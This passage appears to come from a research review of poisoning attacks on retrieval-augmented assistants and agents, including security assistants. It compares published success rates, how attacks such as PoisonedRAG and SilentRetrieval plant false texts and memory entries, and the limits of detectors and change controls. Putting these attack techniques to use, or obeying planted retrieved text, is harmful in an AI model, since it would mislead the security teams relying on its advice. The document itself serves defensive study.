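This qualifies the account by Park and colleagues without overturning it. The DeepSeek model still found most of the flaws, so false claims it could check succeeded far less often than the runtime claims in the practice challenges, but their adoption rate was not near zero. Park and colleagues say that agents reliably reject level 1 claims once they examine the evidence, and the models in Liu and Gao's study evidently did not always examine it. The notes in that study also looked like the output of a trusted tool, which may have made the models less careful than they would be with a stranger's write-up.

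A false assurance tends to produce a verdict of "not affected", which would lead a team to leave a flaw unfixed. In Park and colleagues' study, most of the false claims about real vulnerabilities also concerned a supposed protection.

A model's knowledge from training does not always protect it from wrong retrieved text either. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 outdated documents on subjects where its accuracy without documents was between 92% and 100%, depending on the field. The outdated text overrode the correct answer in 74 of 83 medical cases, 12 of 46 legal cases, 2 of 18 coding cases and 2 of 15 policy cases.

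The low figure for code is encouraging for security assistants, but 18 cases are too few to rely on. Outdated documents, unlike invented ones, were also once correct, and a model may reasonably suspect that its own information is wrong. But the medical result shows that a capable model can know the right answer and still follow the retrieved text. Level 2 describes what a model could reject, and in practice it may reject less.

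### Separating verified from unverified claims

Park and colleagues tested two ways to make agents less likely to adopt false claims. The first was an instruction to distinguish claims the agent could verify using the available material from claims that depended on unseen software or remained unverified. Adoption fell from 100% to zero on four of five practice challenges and to about zero on the fifth. The agents marked the false claims as unsupported and returned to a strategy based on the source code.

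The effect was very large, but the conditions favoured it because the agent had source code or other local evidence to fall back on in each challenge. An agent that correctly labels a claim as unverified still needs other evidence to decide what to do. With a newly disclosed flaw in commercial software, it may have neither the code nor a reliable account of the problem. The instruction can then prevent false confidence without helping the agent find the right answer.

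Other experiments suggest that the result depends heavily on the model and the instruction. Zhurekbay and colleagues tested a published defence that adds sceptical instructions to the prompt. Across five attacks and three collections, the average attack success rate fell from 73% to 20% on GPT-5.2 and from 46% to 17% on DeepSeek-V4-flash. It fell less on Llama 3.1 8B, from 75% to 60%, and on Mistral 7B, from 74% to 70%. They did not include GPT-5.5 in this test.

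A general warning can make a model more likely to endorse a false claim. Dahal and Xiong told Llama 3 8B to be cautious about unreliable evidence. With one poisoned text per question, the share of answers that endorsed the false claim rose from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions. They used a small model and a minimal instruction, so the result does not contradict the success with stronger agents, but it shows that a warning needs to be tested on the model that will receive it.

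Liu and Gao provide a closer comparison because their task was to find vulnerabilities. Their best instruction told the model to treat assurances as claims to verify. It raised accuracy under false assurances by 18 points on the data they used to choose it, but they could not reproduce the gain on new data. Testing several instructions and keeping the best one can make a chance result look like an improvement. Park and colleagues report only five challenges for their instruction, so it also needs to be tested again on new data.

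Making verification a separate task worked better. Liu and Gao used a separate model call to check each note against the code, then showed the auditing model which notes had failed. In a test specified in advance, on 300 new pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, this raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points and did not reduce its accuracy when the notes were true. With a second model, the gain was about half as large and could have been chance. The method takes an extra model call for every claim, and it works only if the code contains the answer.

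### Comparing sources

The second mitigation Park and colleagues tested was to retrieve several sources and have the agent compare them. The agent adopted the false claim substantially less often when a correct document was available, though they give no figures. Without a correct document, the extra sources contained nothing that could refute the claim.

This limits the method most just after a flaw becomes public, when the agent may be able to find only outsiders' write-ups. Several matching pages can look like independent confirmation even if they come from the same source. Voting over separately read passages also needs enough good passages to outweigh the bad ones.

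Restricting the agent to trusted sources would reduce the risk but delay access to new information. Park and colleagues accept that trade-off for mature topics such as the Log4j flaw. For newer flaws, they recommend that when a plan depends mainly on one claim the agent cannot verify, the agent treat the plan as provisional and either look for more evidence or pass the decision to a person. That person needs to see which claim the plan depends on and where it came from. Otherwise, they can judge only the agent's confident explanation, and may accept the false claim for the same reason the agent did.

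## How far laboratory success rates apply to deployed systems

In its designers' test, PoisonedRAG made the system give the false answer to 97% of questions from Natural Questions. Three later studies repeated the attack on questions from the same source and reported rates between 30% and 64%. One of them, *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), used the designers' code. The tests differed in several ways.

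| Test | Poisoned texts per question | Genuine passages | Generator | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues (original) | 5 | 2.7 million | PaLM 2 | Response contains the false answer | 97% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 5 | 2.7 million | GPT-4o-mini | Judge model finds the false answer | 62% |
| *SilentRetrieval* | 1 | 361,000 | Llama 2 7B | Response contains the false answer | 64.3% |
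| *SilentRetrieval*, same responses | 1 | 361,000 | Llama 2 7B | Judge model finds that the response endorses it | 48.2% |
| Lu and colleagues | 1 | 115–127 | Four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters | Judge model finds that the response adopts it | 30–46% |

Collection size cannot explain the lower rates. A poisoned text competes with fewer other texts in a smaller collection, which should make the attack more successful, yet the smallest collection here had the lowest rates.

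The number of poisoned texts probably matters more. The generator usually reads five passages, so an attacker who plants five texts can supply all of them. In Zhang and colleagues' test on HotpotQA, all five passages were poisoned, so the generator had no true passage to compare them with. When *SilentRetrieval* planted three poisoned texts per question instead of one, its success rate rose from 57.5% to 69.2%.

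Results from the same set of responses differed by 16 points depending on the counting method. Dahal and Xiong found a slightly larger gap for the same attack.

The success rate also depends on which model writes the false text. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, which often failed to produce a convincing text. Switching to GPT-4.1 raised the success rate from 62% to 84%, but they kept the cheaper model because they had 15 datasets to cover. An attacker interested in one question can afford the stronger model, so a benchmark can understate the risk as well as overstate it.

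### Five attacks under one protocol

*SilentRetrieval* rebuilt four earlier attacks, including GASLITE, which optimises readable text for retrieval, and compared them with its own under the same conditions. Every test used one poisoned text per question, invented false answers, Contriever as the retriever and Llama 2 7B as the generator.

| Attack | Top-10 hit rate | Response contains the false answer | Response endorses it |
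|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | 72.3% | 51.2% | 38.4% |
| GASLITE | 76.8% | 58.7% | 44.1% |
| PoisonedRAG | 78.6% | 64.3% | 48.2% |
| *SilentRetrieval* | 84.6% | 68.9% | 57.5% |
| Joint-GCG | 81.2% | 78.4% | 62.8% |

*SilentRetrieval* gives Joint-GCG's original success rate as nearly 100%, which makes the fall to 62.8% in the re-run look larger than it was. Wang and colleagues originally reported hit rates of 99% to 100%, but the attack changed answers 87% to 99% of the time. In the setup closest to the re-run, with Natural Questions, Contriever and Llama 3, the rate was 92%. They had already limited the attacker to one text per question, and they counted any response that contained the false answer as a success. By that measure the re-run reached 78.4%, so its stricter counting accounts for a little over half of the fall from 92%. The rest may be due to the older generator, the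 different false answers and differences in how the attack was rebuilt.

The five attacks ranked in the same order when tested on web-search questions with a collection of 8.8 million passages, though their endorsement rates were 2.7 to 4.5 percentage points lower. Comparisons under one protocol therefore look more dependable than any single percentage, although the designer of one of the five attacks ran this comparison.

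The attacks may not have caused some of the successes. *SilentRetrieval* describes the first two attacks in the table as having no component for changing the answer, yet more than half of the responses contained the false answer. The paper attributes this to the generator and judge model that all five attacks shared, but doesn't explain how the false answer got into the responses. If those two rates are a baseline, PoisonedRAG's 64.3% is only about 6 to 13 percentage points higher.

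Chance can also change the results substantially. Lu and colleagues compared their ToxicRAG attack with four others, limiting each to one poisoned text per question. With Llama 3 8B, ToxicRAG succeeded on 88% of Natural Questions items in the main test and on 71% in another run with the same listed settings. The two runs may have drawn different questions. The 17-point gap is more than three times ToxicRAG's lead over the next-best attack in the main test.

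### Larger collections and competing answers

*SilentRetrieval* measured the effect of size by running its own attack on seven collections, always with 3,452 poisoned texts, one for each question.

| Passages | Poisoned share | Questions tested | Top-10 hit rate | Answers endorsing the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3.45% | 3,452 | 86.4% | 59.8% |
| 361,000 | 0.96% | 3,452 | 84.6% | 57.5% |
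| 500,000 | 0.69% | 3,452 | 83.6% | 56.2% |
| 1 million | 0.35% | 3,452 | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| 5 million | 0.069% | 1,500 | 79.3% | 49.1% |
| 10 million | 0.035% | 1,500 | 77.8% | 46.2% |
| 21 million | 0.016% | 1,500 | 74.2% | 41.5% |

As the collection grew 210-fold, the attack's hit rate fell 12 points and its effect on answers fell 18 points. The last three rows come from a sample of the questions, with a margin of error of 2 to 2.5 points. The larger collections combine a fixed core with samples from Wikipedia, so the last row is not a standard test on all of Wikipedia.

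*SilentRetrieval* suggests that answers changed less often because genuine passages diluted the false claim. Another possible reason is that the hit rate counts the top ten passages, while the generator reads only five. A poisoned text that drops from fourth place to eighth still counts as a hit but can no longer affect the answer.

A small poisoned share can make a test look harder for the attacker than it was. Poisoned texts made up only 0.016% of the collection, but each question still had its own. An attacker who wants to corrupt one answer needs one poisoned text, however large the collection is.

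The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues suggests that the number of competing correct answers affects attack success much more than the size of the collection does. Of its 13 attacks, seven are designed to produce a chosen false answer, three to produce a refusal such as "I don't know", and three to produce a refusal only when the question contains a trigger phrase. The researchers ran them on 100 questions from each of five collections, which held 2.7 to 8.8 million passages. The seven false-answer attacks succeeded on 51% to 100% of questions.

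They then made two "expanded" versions of each collection. The smaller added only five correct texts per question, or 500 in all, and the larger added 30 per question. For Natural Questions, 500 texts is about 0.02% of the collection. The next table averages the published success rates over the five collections.

| Attack | Original collections | Five correct texts added per question | Thirty added |
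|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box version | 76% | 23% | 6% |
| Instruction to give the false answer | 95% | 21% | 7% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 94% | 55% | 25% |
| Instruction to refuse | 87% | 1% | Below 1% |

Having five relevant texts per question reduced the success of PoisonedRAG far more than adding 20 million passages reduced the success of the attack in *SilentRetrieval*. The two experiments used different attacks and generators, but those differences probably don't explain such a large gap. In the original Natural Questions collection, most searches returned only one correct text in the top five, so the poisoned texts had little competition.

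Real documents would probably give less protection than the added texts did. GPT-4o-mini wrote those texts to support the correct answer, and each began with the exact question, the same technique PoisonedRAG uses to get its texts retrieved. To write such texts, a defender would need to know both the question and the answer in advance.

CorruptRAG-AK, which presents the true answer as outdated, held up best. Several of the researchers behind the benchmark also designed this attack, but Lu and colleagues also found it much stronger than PoisonedRAG when each used one poisoned text per question, with a success rate of 73% to 77% on Natural Questions.

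The retriever's similarity measure could determine whether an attack worked at all. Phantom, one of the trigger-phrase attacks, succeeded on 0% of Natural Questions items when the retriever used cosine similarity and on 97% when it used the dot product. A report that an attack "works on Contriever" is incomplete unless it also states the similarity measure.

### More elaborate systems

Zhang and colleagues also tried the attacks on six advanced RAG designs. On five of them, including designs that retrieve repeatedly or break a question into parts, PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions was between 48% and 70%, compared with 62% on the basic design.

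The exception was FLARE, at 11%. With FLARE, the model first drafts an answer, and the system retrieves text only if the model gave that draft a low probability. This avoids many poisoned texts but also many useful ones. In the collection with 30 correct texts added per question, where PoisonedRAG hardly worked, FLARE answered 77% of questions correctly, compared with 89% for the basic system. FLARE would probably protect a security assistant least when the question is about a newly disclosed flaw, because the model is then likely to be unsure and retrieve text. Park and colleagues found agents easiest to mislead about such flaws.

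The attacks worked less well in conversations, because the researchers' chat system rewrote the user's last message as a self-contained question before searching, and the new wording matched the planted texts less closely. PoisonedRAG's success rate with GPT-4o-mini fell to 44%. The same test also showed a problem with counting refusals as successes. One trigger-phrase attack scored 30% with GPT-4o-mini and 70% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although the system almost never retrieved the attack's planted texts. The models were presumably declining to answer for other reasons.

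The attacker had unusual help in the tests on agents. Each entry in the agent's memory was labelled with an embedding, and for most attacks the researchers labelled the poisoned entry with the embedding of the target question itself, which all but guarantees retrieval. Even so, the adapted PoisonedRAG succeeded on only 25% of questions with GPT-4o, and on 67% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. None of the benchmark's seven defences combined strong protection with normal accuracy.

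### What the attacker needs first

Published success rates start from a point at which the poisoned text is already in the knowledge base and somebody asks the right question. In a deployed system, neither is certain:

$$P(\text{wrong advice}) = P(\text{stored}) \times P(\text{asked} \mid \text{stored}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{stored, asked})$$

The experiments measure only the last factor. If, hypothetically, one planted page in five enters the store and analysts ask the targeted question in half of those cases, an attack with a laboratory success rate of 48.2% would produce wrong advice about 4.8% of the time. No study here measures those two inputs for a security assistant. An attacker can also publish many pages, so a low chance of success for each one does not make a system safe.

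Lu and colleagues say they did not examine whether any real system would let an attacker add a document. *SilentRetrieval* offers a little evidence. Three volunteers with experience of editing Wikipedia judged 78% of its passages likely to survive a first review, compared with 34% for PoisonedRAG. The study included no genuine passages for comparison, and the volunteers saw only the text, without the history of the account behind it or later scrutiny by other editors. A public exploit repository may have no such review.

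Ten of the benchmark's 13 attacks assume that the attacker knows the target question, which is realistic for the device-security assistant but less so for many other assistants.

Six of the 13 attacks need full access to the retriever, and none needs access to the generator. Joint-GCG needs access to both, plus a view of the passages the system retrieves. Wang and colleagues justify this by arguing that many systems use open-source components and cite their sources. That is plausible for some products, but a company's choice of models may not be public. Knowing the models hardly matters for simple attacks. The black-box version of PoisonedRAG succeeded on 63% to 67% of Natural Questions items with three different retrievers.

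The studies also insert each poisoned text into the index as a complete passage. A deployed system may first strip formatting, remove near-duplicates, split a page into pieces or summarise it. Splitting can separate a false claim from the sentences that match the question, and summarising can replace the exact words that an optimised text depends on. Plain false statements should survive these steps better than optimised strings. None of these four studies measured how these steps affect the attacks, so it is unclear how much of a published success rate would remain.

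### Small curated stores and large open ones

An outsider cannot add an entry to a small internal store just by publishing it, and a person can read every entry. But a single entry may be the only source on its subject. If someone replaces one of the device-security assistant's attack descriptions, the assistant may have no other source on that attack.

ToxicRAG's test on Natural Questions is closer to this situation than to a search of Wikipedia, because the store held little more than one genuine passage per question. The false text usually prevailed even though the attacker had left the genuine passage in place. This suggests that small collections are vulnerable, but it is a poor guide to large ones. A serious limitation is that the researchers put all 100 poisoned texts into the same store, where they made up nearly half of the entries. An organisation with one false entry among a hundred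 good ones would be at less risk.

Attackers can add text more easily to large open collections, and size alone offers little protection. The advantage of these collections is that they may hold several good texts on the same question, which is likely for port scanning or the Log4j flaw. For a newly disclosed flaw, a collection of millions may offer no more protection than a store with a single entry. A security team could learn more by counting the correct passages in the top five results for its common questions, as Zhang and colleagues did, than by counting documents.

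### Evidence of real incidents

All the attacks on security assistants described so far took place in tests that researchers had set up, and the general-purpose studies were similar. *SilentRetrieval* and Lu and colleagues both state that they poisoned no real knowledge base.

The 2026 news report *GEO Poisoning Can Manipulate AI-Generated Answers* (Underhill, 2026) covers a related threat. It describes research showing that changes to public web content can influence AI answers. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is the practice of writing web pages so that AI search tools use them. GEO poisoning targets content on the open web rather than an organisation's own store, but an assistant that reads web pages, as NVIDIA's does, could still pick up an altered page.

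The other threat is memory poisoning, which plants false information in the memory an assistant keeps between conversations. The security company Forcepoint has warned about it (O'Flaherty, 2026, *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*). TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports that in Forcepoint's threat model, hidden text on a web page becomes a "fact" that an agent relies on weeks later in unrelated tasks. The agent stores the false entry itself, so the attacker does not need permission to edit anything.

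None of these warnings and research findings describes a security team that followed advice from a poisoned knowledge base. The closest real-world evidence is the fake and malicious code that earlier researchers found in public exploit repositories. It shows that hostile material is already present in sources that assistants collect text from, but not that any assistant retrieved it or gave worse advice as a result.

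The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare. Wrong advice from a poisoned entry looks like any other mistake by a language model, and a team that corrects the mistake may never look for its source. Investigators would need a record of the passages retrieved for each answer, and a history of who added or changed them, to tell poisoning from an ordinary mistake.

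## Guarding the knowledge base and detecting poisoned entries

The change history that investigators need after an incident can also help prevent one. However, research has concentrated on attacks. Of the work that Mu and colleagues surveyed, 28.4% concerned data poisoning and 14.9% general defence frameworks. The survey lists access control among the defences, but the experiments on detection do not test it.

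### Controls on changes to the store

Write permissions limit who can add or edit entries, and a source record lists where each entry came from and who added it. A digital signature is a code that software computes from a text and a private key, and it no longer matches if anyone changes even one word of the text. A version history keeps the earlier wording, and in a change review, a person checks each proposed edit before it reaches the live store.

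These controls do more against the replacement of entries, as in the threat-analyser test, than against a new false page on the open web.

| Control | Replaced entry in the threat analyser | New false page in a store that collects from the web |
|---|---|---|
| Write permissions | Stop an outsider, but not someone using an authorised account | Little help, because the collecting software does the writing |
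| Source record | Points to the paper or guidance behind the original description | Shows that a stranger wrote the page |
| Signature on each entry | Exposes even a one-word change, unless the attacker can also sign | Confirms who published the page, not whether it is true |
| Version history | Shows the changed words and restores the original | Has no earlier version to compare |
| Review of changes | Lets a reviewer compare old and new wording | Leaves the reviewer to judge the claim on its merits |

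Ikbarieh and colleagues tested no defences, so the middle column is an inference from how their attack worked. Replacement is easier to defend against because the store once held the right text. The mildest edit changed five words in a description of about 50. Someone who read only the new version might take it for clumsy writing, but comparing it with the old version would immediately show that "interfaces" had replaced "ports". A signature check would have exposed all 18 altered descriptions without anyone having to read them.

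Signatures give less protection when text comes from outside sources. If someone compromises a feed's publisher, the feed can carry a valid signature and still pass on false text. Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection*, consider an attacker who can influence threat-intelligence feeds, shared knowledge bases or the software that adds outside information automatically. They expect signing and expert review to keep such an attacker from controlling a large share of a well-run store, but their experiments include neither.

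### Perplexity filters

Garbled text is the easiest kind to find automatically. A language model assigns each word $w_i$ a probability based on the words before it. For a text $d$ of $n$ words, the perplexity is

$$\text{PPL}(d) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

Suppose three consecutive words have probabilities of 1/10, 1/20 and 1/40. Their product is 1/8,000, and the perplexity is the cube root of 8,000, or 20. If an unrelated word with a probability of 1/40,000 replaces the third word, the perplexity rises to 200. A filter rejects any text whose perplexity is above a chosen threshold, so it works well against strings of unrelated words.

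A few odd words in a longer passage have much less effect, because the formula averages over the whole text. In a 50-word passage with a perplexity of 20, making five words 100 times less likely raises the perplexity only to about 32, if the other words' probabilities stay the same. An edit like the one to the port-scanning description could therefore easily pass a filter.

*SilentRetrieval* tested several detectors on its own readable texts and on those from three earlier attacks. The perplexity filter used a threshold of 50, just above the 95th percentile for genuine Natural Questions passages. The table's last five columns give the share of texts each detector flagged.

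| Texts | Average perplexity | Perplexity filter | GPT-4 as a filter | Trained detector | Embedding distance | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 28.4 | Under 5% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 7.3% |
| *SilentRetrieval* | 32.4 | 8.7% | 14.2% | 34.2% | 31.6% | 14.7% |
| GASLITE | 38.6 | 12.3% | 24.6% | 41.7% | 38.4% | Not tested |
| PoisonedRAG | 412.6 | 78.6% | 71.4% | 52.3% | 58.9% | 56.7% |
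| Zhong and colleagues | 847.2 | 94.2% | 89.3% | 67.8% | 72.4% | 83.3% |

The paper's main text attributes the 94.2% rate to Joint-GCG, but its detailed results list that figure under the attack by Zhong and colleagues and have no entry for Joint-GCG. It is safer to rely on the detailed results, although a high rate for Joint-GCG would be plausible because its texts have an average perplexity of 156.

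The filter is close to useless against *SilentRetrieval*'s own texts. It detects 8.7% of them, which is not far above the rate at which it flags genuine passages. At these rates, in the main test collection of 361,000 genuine passages and 3,452 poisoned ones, it would correctly flag about 300 poisoned passages and raise as many as 18,000 false alarms.

The attack in this test deliberately kept each text below the filter's threshold, which gave the attacker an advantage. The filter caught some of the texts only because it calculated perplexity slightly differently. Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem. When *SilentRetrieval* limited its texts to a perplexity of 30, their average fell to 24.7, below that of genuine passages, and 76.3% still reached the top ten results. A filter set at 30 would also reject a large share of the genuine collection.

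Thresholds don't carry over well between collections either. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured perplexity with Llama 2 7B and set one threshold above the scores of 90% of a sample of each collection. Much of the group behind the 13-attack benchmark also worked on this paper. On Natural Questions, the filter missed every poisoned text, including those from PoisonedRAG. On web-search questions, it caught every text from PoisonedRAG's white-box version but also flagged 71.7% of the genuine texts retrieved. A security team would have to set the threshold on its own documents, which are likely to contain command lines, file hashes and flaw identifiers. A language model may assign these as low a probability as garbled text.

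A text can have low perplexity and still make no sense. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (Li, Lupart and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack whose texts are nonsense to a reader but have lower perplexity than those from word-swapping attacks such as HotFlip. A perplexity filter might let them through, even though a person would probably reject them at a glance.

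### Trained detectors and human reviewers

The other automatic detectors tested in *SilentRetrieval* did better on the paper's readable texts, but the best still missed about two thirds of them. That detector, a simplified version of the published RAGuard, was trained on the garbled texts of Zhong and colleagues. It flagged 34.2% of the readable texts, so its training on one attack partly carried over to another. The embedding-distance detector flagged 31.6%. It measures how far a text's embedding lies from the collection's average, allowing for how widely embeddings normally vary in each direction.

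*SilentRetrieval* does not report how many genuine passages these detectors flagged. A detector that finds a third of the poisoned passages is useful if it rarely flags genuine ones, but of little use if it flags them at the same rate.

*RAGSentinel* (2026) gives a general reason to expect detectors that rely on surface features to perform poorly. Attackers control these features and write poisoned documents to look relevant, fluent and plausible. A false claim about a vendor's patch can have the same style and vocabulary as a true one.

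People were not much better at judging isolated passages. In *SilentRetrieval*, ten people with experience in language-processing research rated 600 documents, 150 of each type, from 1 to 5 for fluency, coherence, plausibility and suspiciousness. A document counted as flagged if its combined suspiciousness rating was at least 4.

Reviewers flagged 22 of the 150 *SilentRetrieval* documents and 11 of the 150 genuine ones, a difference that could still be due to chance (p ≈ 0.064). It matters more in practice that they missed 128 of the poisoned documents. On average, they rated the poisoned documents somewhat less fluent and plausible than the genuine ones.

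The reviewers' task was harder than reviewing changes to a security knowledge base. They rated passages on general subjects by appearance, and the study did not ask them to check whether the claims were true. A security analyst could check a claim against the vendor's advisory, look up the contributor and compare the old wording with the new. The 14.7% figure is a good reason not to rely on a quick read, but it is a poor estimate of what a proper review would catch.

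### Detection by position among the embeddings

A detector can also look for entries whose embeddings lie in unusual places. CLD-KB, from *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework*, does this for a store of 60 rules that govern military drones and ground robots. The rules are split equally among workflow, rules of engagement and the machines' capabilities. The poisoned rules mix vocabulary from all three groups so that they rank highly for any command.

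CLD-KB runs two tests on each retrieved rule. The first is a one-class support vector machine, a method that learns a boundary around examples of normal data and flags whatever falls outside. The second, called category spread, measures whether a rule clearly belongs to one group. For a rule $r$ and the set $E_c$ of embeddings in group $c$, it finds the distance to the nearest member:

$$d_c(r) = \min_{e \in E_c} \big(1 - \cos(r, e)\big)$$

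The spread is the difference between the largest and smallest of the three distances:

$$\text{spread}(r) = \max_c d_c(r) - \min_c d_c(r)$$

A rule with distances of 0.10, 0.35 and 0.40 is close to one group and has a spread of 0.30. A rule with distances of 0.20, 0.26 and 0.30 lies between the groups and has a spread of only 0.10, which CLD-KB would treat as a sign of poisoning.

If either test flags a rule, CLD-KB permanently deletes it from the store and replaces it with the next result. The researchers compared CLD-KB with five standard methods for finding outliers, using 24 poisoned rules.

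| Method | Poisoned rules caught | Genuine rules flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DBSCAN | 0 of 24 | Not stated |
| Local outlier factor | 0 of 24 | Not stated |
| K-means | 13 of 24 | Not stated |
| Isolation forest | 13 of 24 | Not stated |
| One-class support vector machine alone | 24 of 24 | 1 of 60 |
| CLD-KB | 24 of 24 | 0 of 60 |

DBSCAN and the local outlier factor flag isolated points, but the poisoned rules lay near the centre of the embeddings for typical commands. With CLD-KB running, no poisoned rule reached the language model for any of the 20 test commands, even when a quarter of the store was poisoned. The checks added about 7 milliseconds to each mission, or less than 0.04% of the total time.

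The perfect score is weak evidence of how CLD-KB would handle other attacks. The researchers designed the poisoned rules to mix categories, built the spread test to find that mixture, and placed the threshold in the gap they observed between genuine and poisoned rules. An attacker could instead write a false rule that clearly belongs to one group. The researchers expect the first test to catch such a rule, but leave testing this to future work.

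The zero false alarms are even weaker evidence, because the 60 genuine rules in the test were the same 60 that the detector had learned from. The published spread formula allows a stored rule to be compared with itself, which would make its distance to its own group zero, an advantage that a new genuine rule would not have.

The support vector machine has a similar problem. It measures the similarity of two rules as

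$$k(x,y) = \exp\left(-0.1\,|x-y|^2\right)$$

where $x$ and $y$ are embeddings of 768 numbers, rescaled so that each number varies by about 1. The average squared distance between two rules is then roughly 1,500, which makes their similarity practically zero. By that measure a rule resembles itself and almost nothing else, so the method would probably flag any new rule, true or false.

CLD-KB flags whatever either of its tests flags, so it should raise at least as many false alarms as either test alone. But it raised none, while the support vector machine, one of those tests, raised one on its own. The difference is unexplained, though the standalone version presumably had different settings.

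Both tests may therefore do little more than recognise the original 60 rules, which a much simpler check could do. To score the experiment, the researchers compared each rule in the prompt with a verified copy of the store and counted anything absent from the copy as poisoned. The same comparison, run before the prompt reached the language model, would have blocked every planted rule. An embedding detector is worth having only if it can tell good new entries from bad ones, which the researchers did not test in this experiment.

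Category spread would probably not help with the threat analyser's altered entries either, because a description of port scanning with five words changed is still mostly about port scanning and does not lie between categories.

### When a detector does harm

Apurba and colleagues tested a related defence on an assistant that classifies network traffic by looking up similar past records. Its store held 2,000 records, each labelled as harmless or as one of nine kinds of attack. The poisoned records were copies of real attack records with the label changed to harmless. The defence compares each record's embedding with the average embedding for each label. If a record is closer to another label's average than to its own label's, the defence ranks it lower.

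The table gives F1 scores averaged over the ten labels.

| Poisoned share | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.270 | 0.274 |
| 1% | 0.265 | 0.270 |
| 5% | 0.242 | 0.241 |
| 10% | 0.225 | 0.216 |
| 20% | 0.201 | 0.186 |
| 30% | 0.167 | 0.154 |

From 10% poisoning upwards, the assistant did slightly worse with the defence than without it. At 30%, the defended assistant kept 57% of the clean system's score, while the undefended one kept 62%. The paper's summary gives a different impression because it reports "recovery" relative to the clean system. When the researchers switched each part of the defence on and off separately, they found that the label check accounted for the loss.

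They explain that moving suspicious records down the list also displaces useful genuine ones. The embeddings may also have been too crude for the task, since a label check can hardly spot a mislabelled record if the embeddings barely separate the labels. In a separate test on clean data, the five retrieved records included one with the correct label for only 19% of queries. XGBoost, a conventional classifier with no language model, scored 0.68 on the queries where the clean assistant scored 0.27.

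One or two poisoned records had no measurable effect on the assistant, with or without the defence. These records were mislabelled copies that did not target a particular query, so the result does not rule out harm from a single entry written to target one.

*TRIS* (Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) uses a second embedding model to check what the first one retrieved. This takes advantage of poor transfer, because text that exploits one retriever's errors may appear anomalous under another. The system also checks for the typical structure of planted text and uses a language model to assess whether the evidence is consistent. It cut the success rate of black-box PoisonedRAG from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on web-search questions.

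The attack success rate on Natural Questions fell only from about 74% to 27.8% for texts optimised with full access to the retriever. If the second embedding model were responsible for most of the detection, these texts should be easier to catch than those from black-box PoisonedRAG. The better result against the black-box texts may be due more to the structural check, since they begin with a copy of the question. Readable text that ranks well on several retrievers would be a harder test for the second model.

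### Signals inside the generator

*RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) classifies the generator's answers rather than the stored text. It uses the generator's activations, the numbers its layers compute, at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer begins. A smaller neural network learns from labelled examples to place the activations behind correct answers in one region and those behind poisoned answers in another. RevPRAG then gives each new answer the label of the nearest labelled example.

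RevPRAG caught at least 96% of poisoned answers in tests with several small open models, four retrievers and three ways of writing the poisoned text. It wrongly flagged 0.1% to 7.5% of correct answers, often about 1% to 2%. A rate of 7.5% would mean 75 false alarms per 1,000 correct answers, a considerable burden for a security team that already has too many alerts.

The method needs access to the generator's internals, so the operator of the threat analyser could not have applied it to ChatGPT-5 Thinking, though the model's provider could. It also needs examples of successful poisoning to train on. Tan and colleagues suggest collecting new examples when new attacks appear, which would leave a gap before the detector was updated.

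Their experiments compare correct answers with answers an attacker chose. A working assistant also gives wrong answers because of outdated documents or its own mistakes, and the main tests do not show whether the detection method would group these with the correct answers or with the attacker's. A security team might still want an alarm on any badly supported answer, but that alarm would not be evidence of an attack.

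### Tracing an entry after a wrong answer

Once someone reports a wrong answer, the team has to find the text that caused it. Zhang and colleagues built RAGForensics to do this. Given the question and the wrong answer, it retrieves the top five texts again and asks a language model whether each one encourages that answer, regardless of whether the answer is true. It removes the texts that do and repeats the search until it has five that don't.

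The researchers tested it on 50 successful attacks for each of three attack methods and three sets of questions. It classified between 97.4% and 99.6% of the texts correctly, missed at most 3.2% of the poisoned ones and flagged at most 2.7% of the genuine ones. A simpler method, which asks the generator to explain which texts it used, was 83% to 100% accurate. If an assistant already cites its sources, those citations may therefore be a good place for an investigator to start.

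Zhang and colleagues also tried two adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knew how RAGForensics worked. In one, the attacker presented the poisoned text as supporting the correct answer. In the other, the attacker included the correct answer alongside the false one. Accuracy stayed above 96%, and the share of poisoned texts that escaped rose to at most 4.7%. This is better evidence of robustness than exists for most of the other detectors, although attackers may have other options.

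RAGForensics works only after someone notices a wrong answer. If a report wrongly clears a vulnerable program, nobody may notice until an intruder exploits the flaw. The method also needs a specific wrong answer to match against the texts, and Zhang and colleagues say that it cannot trace attacks that only cause random errors. It probably could not trace the threat-analyser attack either, because that attack made the advice vaguer and less complete without pushing a particular false claim.

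RAGForensics would probably flag an honest but outdated advisory as well as a planted one, since both can encourage a wrong answer, so a match does not prove malice. Investigators need the source record and version history to tell the two apart, and these can also lead them to other entries that the same person added.

### Text designed on a different model

None of these methods requires knowing which surrogate the attacker used, because they examine the text itself, the target's embeddings or the generator's output, all of which a defender may have. But few of the tests involved text designed on one model and used against another.

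| Method | What the defender needs | How the attacker designed the text in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | A language model and a threshold | On Contriever, for *SilentRetrieval*'s texts; the filter's result does not depend on the target retriever |
| Human review | Reviewers | On Contriever, for *SilentRetrieval*'s texts |
| CLD-KB | A clean store with clear categories | With knowledge of the target's embedding model |
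| Label check by Apurba and colleagues | A clean store with labels | By relabelling records, without a surrogate |
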